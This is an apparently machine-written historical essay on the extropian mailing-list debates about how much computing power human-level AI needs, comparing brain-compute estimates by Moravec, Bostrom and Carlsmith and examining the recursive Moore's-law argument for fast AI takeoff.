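# How much computing power rapid AI progress needs: the early extropian arguments and how they have fared

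## What were the extropians arguing about?

The extropians were a loose association of programmers, researchers, philosophers and libertarians, most of them American, who from the late 1980s onward discussed how technology might remove the limits that biology sets on human life. They used the word "extropy" as the opposite of entropy. Their leading figure, the philosopher Max More, defined it in *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0* (1998) as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. Extropians hoped to live much longer, to copy human minds into computers and to see machines more intelligent than any person. The last two hopes required far better computers than anyone owned in 1990, so extropians regularly discussed how much computing power AI would need before it began to improve very fast, and how much would still depend on somebody finding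 the right software.

More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992, according to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005). More's *Extropy Institute information* (1997) dates the start of the extropians' e-mail list to 1991. The institute also ran conferences, and Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the founders of AI research, gave the keynote address at the June 1995 conference. Bostrom thought the list was perhaps more important than the conferences. He wrote that the quality of its posts varied, "putting it mildly", but that the best were in some respects far ahead of anything in books or journals.

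Bostrom and More both took part in the argument over computing power. Hal Finney, a programmer and cryptographer, wrote on the list and published an article on electronic cash in *Extropy* n.2 (1993). Robin Hanson had been an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, according to *Reason* magazine's page on him, before he turned to economics. He tested most claims about the future against the history of economic growth. Eugene Leitl posted at length about processors, memory chips and programs that evolve. Eliezer Yudkowsky, self-taught and still in his teens in 1998, openly intended to build a superintelligence (an intellect much better than the best human minds in practically every field).

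Two people outside the circle supplied much of what these six argued over. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated the brain's speed, and Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made the forecast.

### Vinge's forecast

Vinge wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored in March 1993. He claimed that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event "the Singularity", meaning a point past which existing models of the future stop working. He saw four ways to get there: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. The first three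 depend largely on hardware, and he based his date mostly on the steady improvement of hardware over the previous decades.

Vinge wrote that it is probably foolish to expect human-level AI, meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work a person can, until machines are as powerful as a human brain. He allowed that a weaker machine might run a human-level mind in slow motion, but he thought this far-fetched. He also expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts, so human-level AI would probably arrive only once hardware was *substantially* more powerful than the brain. He therefore treated brain-equivalent hardware (a machine whose raw speed matches an estimate of the brain's, whatever software it has) as necessary, or nearly so, but not sufficient. His forecast included dates but no estimate of how long the software would take, which is a real gap.

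### Moore's law and the units

The hardware trend behind the forecast is usually called Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of transistors on each chip was growing exponentially. Bostrom's rough version is that computing power doubles every eighteen months to two years. With a doubling time of T years, power grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) over t years. A tenfold increase, or order of magnitude, takes about 3.3 doublings, or five to seven years. Moravec wrote in *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1995) that calculating machines were improving a thousandfold every twenty years, which is about one doubling every two years.

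A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of these a machine performs each second. In June 1998, in a post headed *Re: MEDIA*, Leitl mentioned a new chip for personal computers, the AMD K6-2, that reached 1.3 billion FLOP/s. At that speed it would complete about 1.1 × 10^14 FLOP in a day. People still confuse the rate (FLOP/s) with the total (FLOP). Older texts often measure speed in MIPS, millions of instructions per second, as Moravec did in a 1998 paper that put the whole brain at about 100 million MIPS.

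If computing power doubles at a steady rate, the date when computers match the brain depends on how much computing power the brain has. Vinge reported on a workshop held in August 1992 by Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker. A minority of the participants believed that the largest computers were already within three orders of magnitude of the brain, a gap that would close in fifteen to twenty years at the pace of Moore's law. Most agreed with Moravec that parity was ten to forty years away. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute much more than people generally believed, in which case the machines of 1992 might have been ten orders of magnitude short. Closing that gap would take fifty to sixty-six years of steady doubling, but Vinge thought that in this case the doubling would falter.

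### The discussion of September 1998

Hanson felt that conversations about the singularity ranged too widely for anyone to examine the idea critically, so he organised a narrower one. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) recorded inviting 34 people to comment on Vinge's claims, among them Minsky, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 had described how machines that design better machines could set off an "intelligence explosion". Thirteen people sent comments, including More, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Hanson himself. Vinge replied to them, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join in on the extropians list.

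Early in the open discussion, Hanson's *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* (1998) identified timing as the central issue. He wrote that most thoughtful people would grant that, given a billion years, our descendants could build superhuman minds and a world we can hardly picture. He asked why Vinge expected the minds within decades and the new world within a few years after that.

In a reply that Hanson forwarded to the list on 16 September, Vinge reduced his point to two claims: superhuman intelligence looks plausible if technical progress continues for some more years, and it would bring forms of progress that are harder to understand than past ones. Neither claim was about how fast progress would be. Hanson wrote back "O.K. Uncle" and admitted that he had been wrong to expect a specific analysis from Vinge.

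Yudkowsky made the most definite claim about hardware and speed. Hanson had tried to keep Yudkowsky's theory out of the discussion, telling him on 11 September that its assumptions were too unusual to stand in for Vinge's. But a week later Yudkowsky posted a forecast. He thought he could have an intelligence of superhuman scientific ability running within five years, given computing power equal to a human brain and the help of a Manhattan Project. He expected the singularity to follow between one hour and one year later.

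### Three intervals

Vinge's forecast has three separate intervals. The first is the wait for hardware, which lasts until brain-equivalent machines exist. The second is the software gap, from those machines to human-level AI. The third is takeoff, from human-level AI to superintelligence. Yudkowsky's forecast has the last two. Vinge and others on the list called a takeoff "hard" if it was fast, roughly hours to months, and "soft" if it took years or decades. Keeping the intervals apart clears up much of the confusion in the debate, since two people could give the same date for superintelligence and disagree about the length of all three.

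Moravec and Vinge expected to wait decades for the hardware. Moravec expected a personal computer to match human intelligence less than fifty years after 1995. Finney thought that computers would make up most of the combined thinking power of people and machines within a few decades. Leitl wrote in *Re: PROJ: Flare* (2001) that the seed of a superintelligence would be a number-crunching project with a large "hardware hunger", even by the standards of machines a decade away. Yudkowsky was the exception, believing that a substantial fraction of the Internet of 1998 would be enough, though he allowed ten years instead of five if he had less than a brain's worth of computing power.

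That last claim relies on what people now call software progress, which is any improvement in algorithms, data or training methods that achieves the same performance with less computing power. A program that needs half as many operations for the same result brings the hardware date forward by one doubling time. With enough software progress, human-level AI could come before brain-equivalent hardware, and the software gap would be negative. Vinge thought this unlikely, but Yudkowsky was planning on it if he had to.

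The participants divided along different lines over the software gap itself. In his comment for the September discussion, Bostrom gave his intuition that neural networks or genetic algorithms (programs that improve by random variation and selection) would succeed fairly soon on adequate hardware, perhaps in a few years, though he added that nobody could be sure. Leitl, in *RE: Singularity?* (1999), expected AI to be "comparatively easy" on the right hardware, provided that people evolved it. He thought hand-coded AI would never become relevant, and he told the list that Yudkowsky was wrong about this.

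Hanson took the other side. He read the history of AI as evidence that progress needs very many small insights, which take years of reading and experience to accumulate. In *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* (1998), Yudkowsky drew the opposite lesson from the career of the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, who by Yudkowsky's account had succeeded with one big insight and then failed with many smaller ones. This was probably their most important disagreement, since a small team might find a handful of insights in five years but not a million. Another poster, John Clark, objected that even a billion small insights would be no obstacle if the rate of discovery rose astronomically. Hanson replied that he would first need to hear why it should rise. Clark's objection helps only once machines do much of the discovering, and the software gap is the period before they can do everything a researcher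 does.

Alexander Chislenko, a regular on the list, put the case for a long gap more bluntly. Suppose, he wrote, that we can model the intelligence of a small insect now, and that in forty years we have machines a million times faster with a million times the memory. Without better design methods, we would get only a lot of very fast insects.

Vinge took that possibility more seriously than his reputation suggests. When he ranked the outcomes in September 1998, he put a very hard takeoff first and, second, a world with no singularity because people never learn to manage complex software. He made up a law for that second world, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each tenfold gain in hardware power would then add the same amount to software's effectiveness, so exponential progress in hardware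 would produce only linear progress in software. AI would then advance slowly even if computing power were plentiful. Vinge did not assert that the law was true, and he left "effectiveness" undefined.

People who agreed about nearly everything else disagreed about takeoff, or how fast AI would improve after reaching human level. More was sure that human-level AI would come, but he thought that large improvements beyond it might take years, decades or even centuries. He pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence, yet human cognitive scientists have not made anyone much smarter. Hanson argued that engineers make the easy improvements first, so the remaining ones get harder even as the AI making them gets more capable. Yudkowsky and Vinge expected each improvement to speed up the next. Ten years later, in 2008, Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues returned to the question in essays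 such as "AI Go Foom".

### What the computing power is for

When the extropians asked whether a computer was big enough, they usually meant big enough to *run* a mind. Comparisons with the brain give the computing speed, in MIPS or FLOP/s, that a finished program would need to think as fast as a person.

Developing the program can use computing power in two further ways. One is training, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts the program's internal settings, using examples or trials, until it performs well. The natural measure for training is a total, in FLOP. The other is experimentation, in which researchers build and test many candidate designs, most of them useless, to learn which ones are worth training at full size.

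A computer powerful enough to run a mind could still be far too slow to find it through a breeding program. As a made-up example, suppose that a brain-equivalent machine takes one day to test a candidate mind, and that the program needs a thousand candidates in each of a thousand generations. The search would take a million machine-days, which is over 2,700 years on one machine or almost three years on a thousand.

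In *Re: Let's hear Eugene's ideas* (2000), Leitl named two bottlenecks, fast enough hardware and a way to "program" it, and proposed using existing hardware to search for the second. He wanted to evolve populations of simulated creatures together inside a fast simulation of the world, which would take computing power for the creatures, the simulation and all the generations that failed. Leitl wrote that Yudkowsky was "below my radar screen" as long as he did not own hardware of that calibre and "way beyond". A 2001 post in the thread *Keeping AI at bay* made a similar complaint about the whole field, that real evolutionary algorithms did not exist yet because poor hardware restricted everyone to toy populations and too few generations.

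In July 1999 Leitl imagined a machine with 100,000 processors that shuffled instructions around the clock until it found good ways of mutating its own code. Yudkowsky replied in *Re: COMP: AI substrate* (1999) that the result would be just a very big pattern-catcher. He put his hopes in a "seed AI", his term for a program built to understand and rewrite its own code. He thought a few people could design one if they understood intelligence well enough.

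Yudkowsky once considered that the design work might itself need a supercomputer. In December 1999 the list was discussing Blue Gene, a supercomputer that IBM had just announced. In *Re: Blue Gene* (1999), he wrote that a decent seed AI should be able to adapt itself to such hardware without needing raw power beforehand. He ended the post by saying it would be worse "if we can't develop the seed architecture without the hardware."

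## How much hardware did they think a mind needs?

Vinge, Leitl and Yudkowsky all measured computers against the human brain, so to predict when a machine would match it, they needed an estimate of the brain's computing power. The two estimates in circulation were Moravec's, about 10^14 operations per second, and Bostrom's, about 10^17. This thousandfold gap is only ten doublings, so it moves the predicted date by ten years if computers double in power every year and by twenty if they double every two years.

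### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from a piece of nervous tissue that engineers understood fairly well. The retina, at the back of the eye, picks up light, but it also detects edges and movement at about a million points in the image, roughly ten times a second. Moravec had spent years writing programs that did the same for robots, and he knew that efficient software needs about 100 instructions for each detection. That gives

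10^6 points × 10 detections per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he multiplied by 100,000 and got 10^14 instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS. A year later Moravec, in *Rise of the Robots*, did the sum by weight. He set 1,500 grams of brain against 0.02 grams of image-processing circuitry, a ratio of 75,000, and rounded to the same answer.

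The weak step is the last multiplication, which assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing per gram as the retina. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is flat, stereotyped and highly optimised, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might do far more. He also wanted to compare neuron counts instead of volumes. By his count, the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and he concluded that Moravec's figure might be ten to a hundred times too small. But a smaller ratio gives a smaller requirement, of 10^12 to 10^13. Moravec defended using volume, arguing that evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one big one. He granted that the retina might be unusually dense or sparse in computation, so his figure could be too high or too low.

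### Counting synapses

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, worked up from single nerve cells. He took 10^11 neurons, each with about 5,000 synapses (the junctions through which neurons signal to one another), about 100 signals per second through each synapse, and 5 bits of information per signal:

10^11 × (5 × 10^3) × 10^2 × 5 = 2.5 × 10^17.

He wrote this as 10^17 operations per second, counting one bit as one operation by convention. Bostrom thought the true value could not be much higher and might be much lower, because large pools of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise. He therefore used his own figure as a ceiling and Moravec's as a floor. Sandberg's estimate of 10^16 fell between them. He grouped the cortex into about 10^8 columns of neurons with 10^14 links among them, and assumed 100 spikes per second on each link and one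 instruction per spike.

Moravec's floor of 10^14 instructions per second allows 1,000 for each neuron, which he admitted was probably too few to simulate an actual neuron. It is enough only if programmers know how to replace a group of a thousand neurons with a short, efficient routine that does the same job. Bostrom saw that people might learn to write such routines only after building a whole brain without them, which would be too late to reduce the hardware needed for that first brain. So we can't estimate how much hardware a mind needs without knowing something about how good the software will be.

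### From operations to dates

The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. If computing power doubles every T years, the wait for a machine of speed S is T × log2(S / (1.5 × 10^12)) years. Bostrom tried doubling times of 12 and 18 months.

| Speed needed | Multiple of the 1997 machine | Doublings | Date at 12 months | Date at 18 months | Bostrom's dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
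| 10^14 | 67 | 6.1 | early 2004 | early 2007 | 2004 and 2008 |
| 10^17 | 67,000 | 16.0 | end of 2013 | end of 2021 | |
| 2.5 × 10^17 | 167,000 | 17.3 | spring 2015 | end of 2023 | 2015 and 2024 |

He evidently calculated his dates for the ceiling from the unrounded product. They are for the world's best supercomputers, and he allowed up to another decade before people working on general AI would have machines that fast. His "wild guess" for the software was about fifteen years, or 2012, by which time neuroscientists might know enough about how the brain learns for programmers to copy the principles.

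Bostrom (2000), in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, repeated the extrapolation with a more cautious doubling time of two years. IBM was planning a Blue Gene machine of 10^15 operations per second for about 2005. Getting from there to the ceiling of 10^17 would take 6.6 doublings, or a little over thirteen years, so he expected computers to reach it before 2019.

These forecasts did well. In a postscript of October 2005, Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second. This was less than planned, but it exceeded Moravec's estimate and fell within the window of 2004 to 2008. As for the ceiling, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) names Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, as the leading AI supercomputer of 2019. The leading system of March 2025, xAI's Colossus, ran at 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. That was over fifty times as fast as Summit, so Summit ran at a few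 times 10^18. Both figures are theoretical maximums for the short 16-bit numbers that suit AI programs, so they somewhat overstate the machines' speed. Even so, Colossus had about two million times Moravec's requirement and 800 times Bostrom's.

AI researchers got brain-equivalent hardware, on the low estimate, roughly when Bostrom said they would. His extra decade puts the date at 2014 to 2018. Nvidia launched the V100, a chip that many of them used, in 2017. It ran at about 10^14 FLOP/s and cost around $10,000 by 2020. Moravec had expected the same computing power in home computers before 2030, for about $1,000.

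Software progressed more slowly than predicted. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom reported no dramatic breakthrough in general AI, and in March 2008 he added that he thought superintelligence by 2033 was less than 50% likely. Yudkowsky had asked for a brain's worth of computing power and five years. Those five years would have started in 2005 on one estimate and more than a decade later on the other.

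### Did AI progress track hardware?

Moravec argued that faster computers would lead to cleverer programs, because AI programs improve about as fast as the computers available to AI researchers. In computer vision, 1 MIPS was enough to follow a white line, 10 MIPS a complicated grey patch, and 100 MIPS a road. Programs that read printed text relied on hand-made rules when computers ran at 10 MIPS, and began to learn unusual typefaces from examples once computers passed 100 MIPS.

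Computers became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, yet AI disappointed almost everyone. Moravec answered this objection by arguing that AI researchers had seen none of the increase. *Power and Presence* (1998), a summary of a chapter from his then-forthcoming book, describes how their budgets shrank as fast as computing got cheaper. They used $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations a few years later. Throughout, they had about 1 MIPS, which he rated as barely the brainpower of an insect. After 1990 prices had little further to fall, so the power available to researchers rose instead, to 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. Programs began to recognise speech and steer cars across the country. In 1996 a program called EQP, running for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer, proved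 a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years.

Chess was the main exception to the long stall, because computer makers lent their best machines to it for the publicity. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions per second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine each position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to a machine of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and he took the close match as support for the retina estimate.

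This is weak support, because nobody had measured how efficiently Kasparov's brain plays chess, and a tenth or a three-hundredth would have sounded about as plausible. The forty-year record of chess programs is better evidence. They went from atrocious to world champion with what Moravec called a handful of good ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences they could search. He was probably right about the pace, at least for chess.

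### Hanson's objections

Hanson wrote in March 1998 that the paper had made him seriously consider becoming more hopeful about AI. He then asked whose computer progress was supposed to depend on. If it was the typical researcher's, a funder could speed up progress enormously by firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it was the fastest machine available to any AI researcher, Moravec had to show what that machine was between 1960 and 1990. Hanson believed that some researchers had used Connection Machines, computers with thousands of small processors, before 1990.

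During a sabbatical in 1992, Moravec fitted a robot program onto a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors in half a dozen different ways. Because the processors communicated slowly, he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, compared with 20 from the workstation on his desk. He agreed that taking the equipment from 99% of AI sites and giving it to the remaining 1% would multiply the computing power of each researcher who received it by 100, a gain of about seven years, but he thought the political fallout would cut the budget by 90%. Hanson pointed out that by Moravec's logic this would still be worthwhile.

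Moravec built a small model in which a thousand researchers each use a 100 MIPS computer costing $100,000 a year, human-level AI needs 10^8 MIPS, and the price of computing halves annually. The required millionfold increase takes twenty doublings, so AI arrives in year 20. If fewer researchers share the same computer budget, each gets more computing power, and AI arrives sooner: in year 19 with 500 researchers, year 17 with 125, and year 14 with ten, provided they can make all the necessary discoveries in time. Moravec did not believe that ten could. He wrote that "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets," and that ten researchers would not get through enough trial and error.

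That is a large concession, because it means progress is limited by the number of people trying things as well as by the speed of their machines. Hanson replied that the model needed an economic production function, a formula for the rate of successful trials given the number of researchers and the power of their computers. He added that if extra workers never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop research immediately and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough. Nobody would run a research field like that, presumably because later discoveries build on earlier ones.

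Hanson also objected to Moravec's choice of examples, which were chess, vision, speech and handwriting. He said that many AI researchers had long avoided these fields because they saw that processor speed limited progress there. They had gone into fields where the limit seemed to be how much a program knew, and they blamed slow progress on the amount of knowledge that somebody had to encode. Faster machines would not obviously help them. Moravec answered that Allen Newell, Herbert Simon, John McCarthy and their followers had made a "giant mistake" in trying to get intelligence from the conscious surface of thought, when most thought is unconscious and needs enormous computing power as well as terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether faster hardware would help gather those terabytes faster. Moravec allowed that other bottlenecks would appear if somebody gave a few researchers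 100 trillion operations per second overnight, but maintained that "under current circumstances" computer power set the pace.

Hanson had the stronger argument. Moravec's record shows that researchers with too little computing power got little done and that some fields advanced quickly once they had more, but it does not show that hardware alone would have been enough for the fields he left out.

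### Moravec's moving dates

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to have enough power for human-level AI before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to have it by 2030. By November 1999 he was predicting that machines would reach human intelligence by 2040. Finney wrote that month that, over about a decade, Moravec had pushed AI back by ten to thirty years, which was "not a very encouraging rate of progress".

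Brian Atkins, another member of the list, replied the same day that a computer capable of human-level AI is not the same thing as human-level AI. He was right, and the slippage mostly disappears when the dates for hardware and for AI are compared separately. Moravec's date for cheap hardware was 2030 in 1988 and "before 2030" in 1998, even though he had raised the requirement tenfold, from 10^13 to 10^14 operations per second. Faster doubling of computing power made up the difference. His date for human-level robots was also fairly steady. In *Mind Children* he imagined robots working alongside people in half a century, or around 2038, and in a 1995 *Wired* interview, now in Elon University's collection of predictions, he already expected robots as smart as people by 2040.

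His dates were not perfectly consistent. In the peer commentary of April 1998 he wrote of working patiently "towards AI around 2020", and his 1999 article gives both 2050, in the subtitle, and 2040, in the text, as the date by which robot brains would start to rival human intelligence. But he usually expected finished minds about ten years after cheap hardware, and he never explained very precisely why the gap should be that long.

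### Later estimates of the brain

The most thorough reassessment came two decades later, in Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and compared several methods. One adds up the operations needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to do the same tasks, much as Bostrom had done. Another scales up from a part of the brain that engineers can already imitate, as Moravec had done. A third sets an upper limit using the brain's energy supply and the minimum energy physically needed to erase a bit.

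Carlsmith found it plausible that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain's abilities. He thought 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. He put less weight on estimates scaled up from the retina, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain. His figures assume the right software, and a cleverly designed program might need less. He also stressed that neuroscientists have no consensus on the matter.

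Newer work has not narrowed the range. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives 10^15 to 10^17, with a central value of 10^16, and explains that there is no canonical answer because the total depends on which brain events count as operations. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10^15. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, starts from the same figure and raises it to 10^24 FLOP per year, or about 3 × 10^16 per second, on the grounds that the brain is very efficient.

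Some estimates are higher. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) estimates 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.72 × 10^18 operations per second by multiplying 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 operations per spike and by 1,000 to 2,000 spikes per second. That firing rate is the fastest a neuron can physically reach, ten to twenty times Bostrom's average, so the result is closer to a maximum than to a working requirement. In his 2005 postscript, Bostrom calculated that simulating a whole brain in fine biological detail would take about 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. He based this on the Blue Brain project, which planned to simulate a column of 10,000 neurons at that level of detail on a computer of 2.28 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Models that include more biological detail need more computing power, and nobody yet knows how much of that detail matters for thinking.

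### What equal speed can show

If these figures are anywhere near right, they explain some of AI's early failures. Bostrom argued that researchers in the 1970s could not have succeeded, whatever programs they wrote, because their computers were about a hundred million times too slow. By the same reasoning, once hardware passes the estimate, slow computers are no longer a good explanation for failure.

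Having enough computing power does not mean that a mind is close. Wlodzislaw Duch, a Polish researcher in computational intelligence, told Moravec in the peer commentary that speed is only one necessary condition and the right structure is another. The clearest illustration is the worm *C. elegans*, which has 300 neurons and whose wiring diagram biologists published in 1986. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, consumer hardware is easily powerful enough to simulate the worm, yet the best models reproduce only basic behaviour such as a zigzag crawl. Modellers lack data on how the neurons behave and affect one another. The worm shows that neither plentiful computing power nor a wiring diagram supplies the software, but it does not prove that AI is hard, because engineers need not copy a nervous system to build AI.

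The same comparison is now possible at human scale. LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer, topped the November list from TOP500 (2026) at 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used most of the machine to simulate 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. They sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, 24 times the speed that Carlsmith thought was probably enough. They used brain scans to set how densely the regions connect, but the program generates the individual synapses at random. The strengths of the synapses never change, so the network cannot learn by adjusting them. Feng and colleagues left learning out because biologists do not know enough to specify it across a whole brain. The simulation produces patterns of firing, which are steadier in its normal version than in its epileptic one, but it does not see, speak or solve problems.

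Operations per second also leave out memory and communication. The brain emulation report puts a simple simulation of a mouse brain at about 10^14 FLOP/s, which a single modern chip can reach. But the simulation also needs one to two terabytes of memory, and such chips have at most 288 gigabytes. Moravec's 40 MIPS from a Connection Machine was an early example of this problem. Carlsmith's figures also leave out the computation needed for training.

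Moravec said what would prove him wrong. If more computing power does not eventually lead to human-level abilities, he wrote in 1999, people will someday find particular skills that robots cannot acquire even when their computers match the whole brain. Such a failure would be hard to interpret. A robot in 2006 that could not clear a table, even when controlled by Blue Gene/L, might have lacked some ability that brains have and computers don't, or it might only have lacked the right software.

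## Why did they expect faster computers to bring runaway progress?

The extropians expected faster computers to bring runaway progress because computers could help improve computers. If programs designed the chips they ran on, each better chip would speed up the programs, and they would finish designing the next one sooner. Without this feedback, a machine as fast as a brain would add at most one thinker to the billions the world already has.

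Yudkowsky put this argument to the list on 16 November 1996. Hanson had just pointed out that each step in getting smarter might be so much harder than the last that even smarter beings would take longer over it. Yudkowsky (1996) answered that he needed only faster beings, not smarter ones. He wrote, "All you need is recursive Moore's Law." He argued that computer power doubles every two years, so it doubles every two *subjective* years, meaning years as the researchers experience them. Once computers could do the research as well as people, each doubling would take half as much calendar time as the one before, and computer power would go to infinity in four years.

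### Adding up the series

Suppose that programs as capable as human chip designers take over the work today, thinking at human speed. They need two years to double the speed of computers. Then they move onto the new chips, think twice as fast, and get through the next two years of work in one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months. The total is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 2 / (1 − 1/2) = 4 years.

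After n doublings, 4 × (1 − 1/2^n) years have passed. Five doublings take 3.9 years. Ten doublings, which make a thousandfold gain, are complete about a day and a half before the end of the fourth year. (If the designers upgraded continuously instead of waiting for each doubling, the total would be 2/ln 2, or about 2.9 years.)

In *Whose fault are the infinities?* (1999), Yudkowsky asked the list whether he was the first to suggest that the process might actually reach infinity. He dated the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity", which contains the argument, to early 1996. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had already published a version of the argument in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985).

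The sum is finite because each term is half the one before, and this halving depends on several assumptions. Each doubling must take about two subjective years of work, however advanced the chips already are. Everything else that goes into a new chip, including factories and laboratory tests, must speed up along with the designers' thoughts. Better chips must also make each designer think faster, which is not quite what Moore's law predicts. Ken Clements, another member of the list, pointed out that the same program on the same computer will run no faster next year. A given sum of money will buy more instructions per second, partly because machines get faster and partly because they get cheaper. Cheaper machines would give the project more designers, who might get in each other's way.

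Yudkowsky stated most of these assumptions himself twelve years later. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), he imagined that chip designers, and everyone who buys chips or invests in factories, live as software on the chips they make. He supposed that robots improve at the same rate, so that the designers' hands and eyes keep up with their brains. Let y be the subjective time that has passed, and let computer speed grow as e^y. Subjective time then passes at the rate

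dy/dt = e^y, which gives y = −ln(C − t),

and y goes to infinity at the finite date C. He called the scenario not "the tiniest bit realistic" and noted that physics almost certainly forbids infinite computation in a finite time.

He also used the model to show what a pause in Moore's law would do. If chip speeds stall for ten subjective years when the designers are running 64 times as fast as people, the pause lasts about eight calendar weeks. A permanent physical limit would end the series at whatever speed the chips had reached. But six doublings before the limit would still give a 64-fold gain in just under four years, so the argument doesn't require speed to become infinite.

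Leitl (1996) rejected this premise, telling the list that computers were "in the saturation zone already" and that memory access was hardly getting faster. He expected a jump in performance when machines with many processors became common, then a wait for nanotechnology once chipmakers reached the limits of printing circuits with light. He was too early about saturation, at least in the number of transistors on a chip, which kept doubling for decades. His complaint about memory was sounder, because a program that spends its time waiting for data gains little from a faster processor.

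### Do more researchers mean faster doubling?

Hanson (1996) replied to the four lines the next day with two objections. The first was that computer power does not equal smartness. This is true, but the series starts only when programs can already do a chip designer's job, and after that it depends only on speed. The objection does show that the series cannot explain where those programs come from, since faster chips alone would produce Chislenko's very fast insects rather than programs that can design chips.

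Hanson's other objection was that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument to show that computer power doubles every two subjective years. He explained this in September 1998, after calling Yudkowsky's essay the closest he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth. Hanson was unsure whose thinking was supposed to set the pace. If it was all of humanity's, doubling times should have shortened as the world's population tripled after 1930, but they had not shortened in proportion. If it was only the thinking of people who worked on computer hardware, there were far more of them than fifty years before, again without a matching gain in speed. He doubted that crowds of computer researchers would have achieved much in 1700. He also didn't think that doubling the number of researchers next year would halve the doubling time, and he asked whether anyone had figures on this.

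Economists produced good figures nineteen years later. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) added up each year's research spending from 1971 to 2014 at 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-making equipment. They divided it by the wage of highly educated workers to estimate how many researchers the money could have hired. By 2014 this research effort had grown 18-fold. The number of transistors on a chip had kept doubling about every two years, so each researcher was contributing one eighteenth as much to the growth rate. If doubling times had shortened in proportion to research effort, the number of transistors would have been doubling every six weeks by 2014. The increase in effort depends on whose research is counted, and their other industry-wide measures range from 8-fold to 26-fold.

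Hanson was right about the facts. Bostrom wrote in 1998 that the doubling time for processor speed had fallen from two years to eighteen months about fifteen years earlier, which makes progress a third faster. But research effort would have grown about sixfold between 1971 and 1998, at the average rate that Bloom and colleagues measured.

But his facts weaken the series much less than he probably thought. Bloom and colleagues fitted a formula in which a technology's growth rate is proportional to S × A^(−β), where A is the level of the technology, S is research effort, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find (if β is 0, they don't). Transistor counts grew about 35% a year while the productivity of chip research fell about 7% a year, so β for chips is 7/35, or 0.2. To arrive on schedule, each doubling therefore takes 2^0.2 times as much effort as the last, or about 15% more. Yudkowsky's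 designers think twice as fast after each doubling, so their effort rises by 100%, far more than the 15% needed.

Putting the formula into the series, with a fixed number of designers whose effort rises in step with the speed of their chips, makes each doubling take 2^(β − 1) times as long as the one before:

| β | First four doublings, in years | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Yudkowsky's series) | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | infinite speed after 4 years |
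| 0.2 (chips) | 2, 1.15, 0.66, 0.38 | infinite speed after 4.7 years |
| 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | steady exponential growth |
| 3.4 (the US economy) | 2, 11, 56, 294 | progress slows down |

So the 18-fold increase in effort delays the predicted point of infinite progress by only about eight months. Chip research has the mildest diminishing returns of any field for which Bloom and colleagues estimated rising difficulty. Its productivity fell quickly because the industry kept expanding its research, which made chips several million times better.

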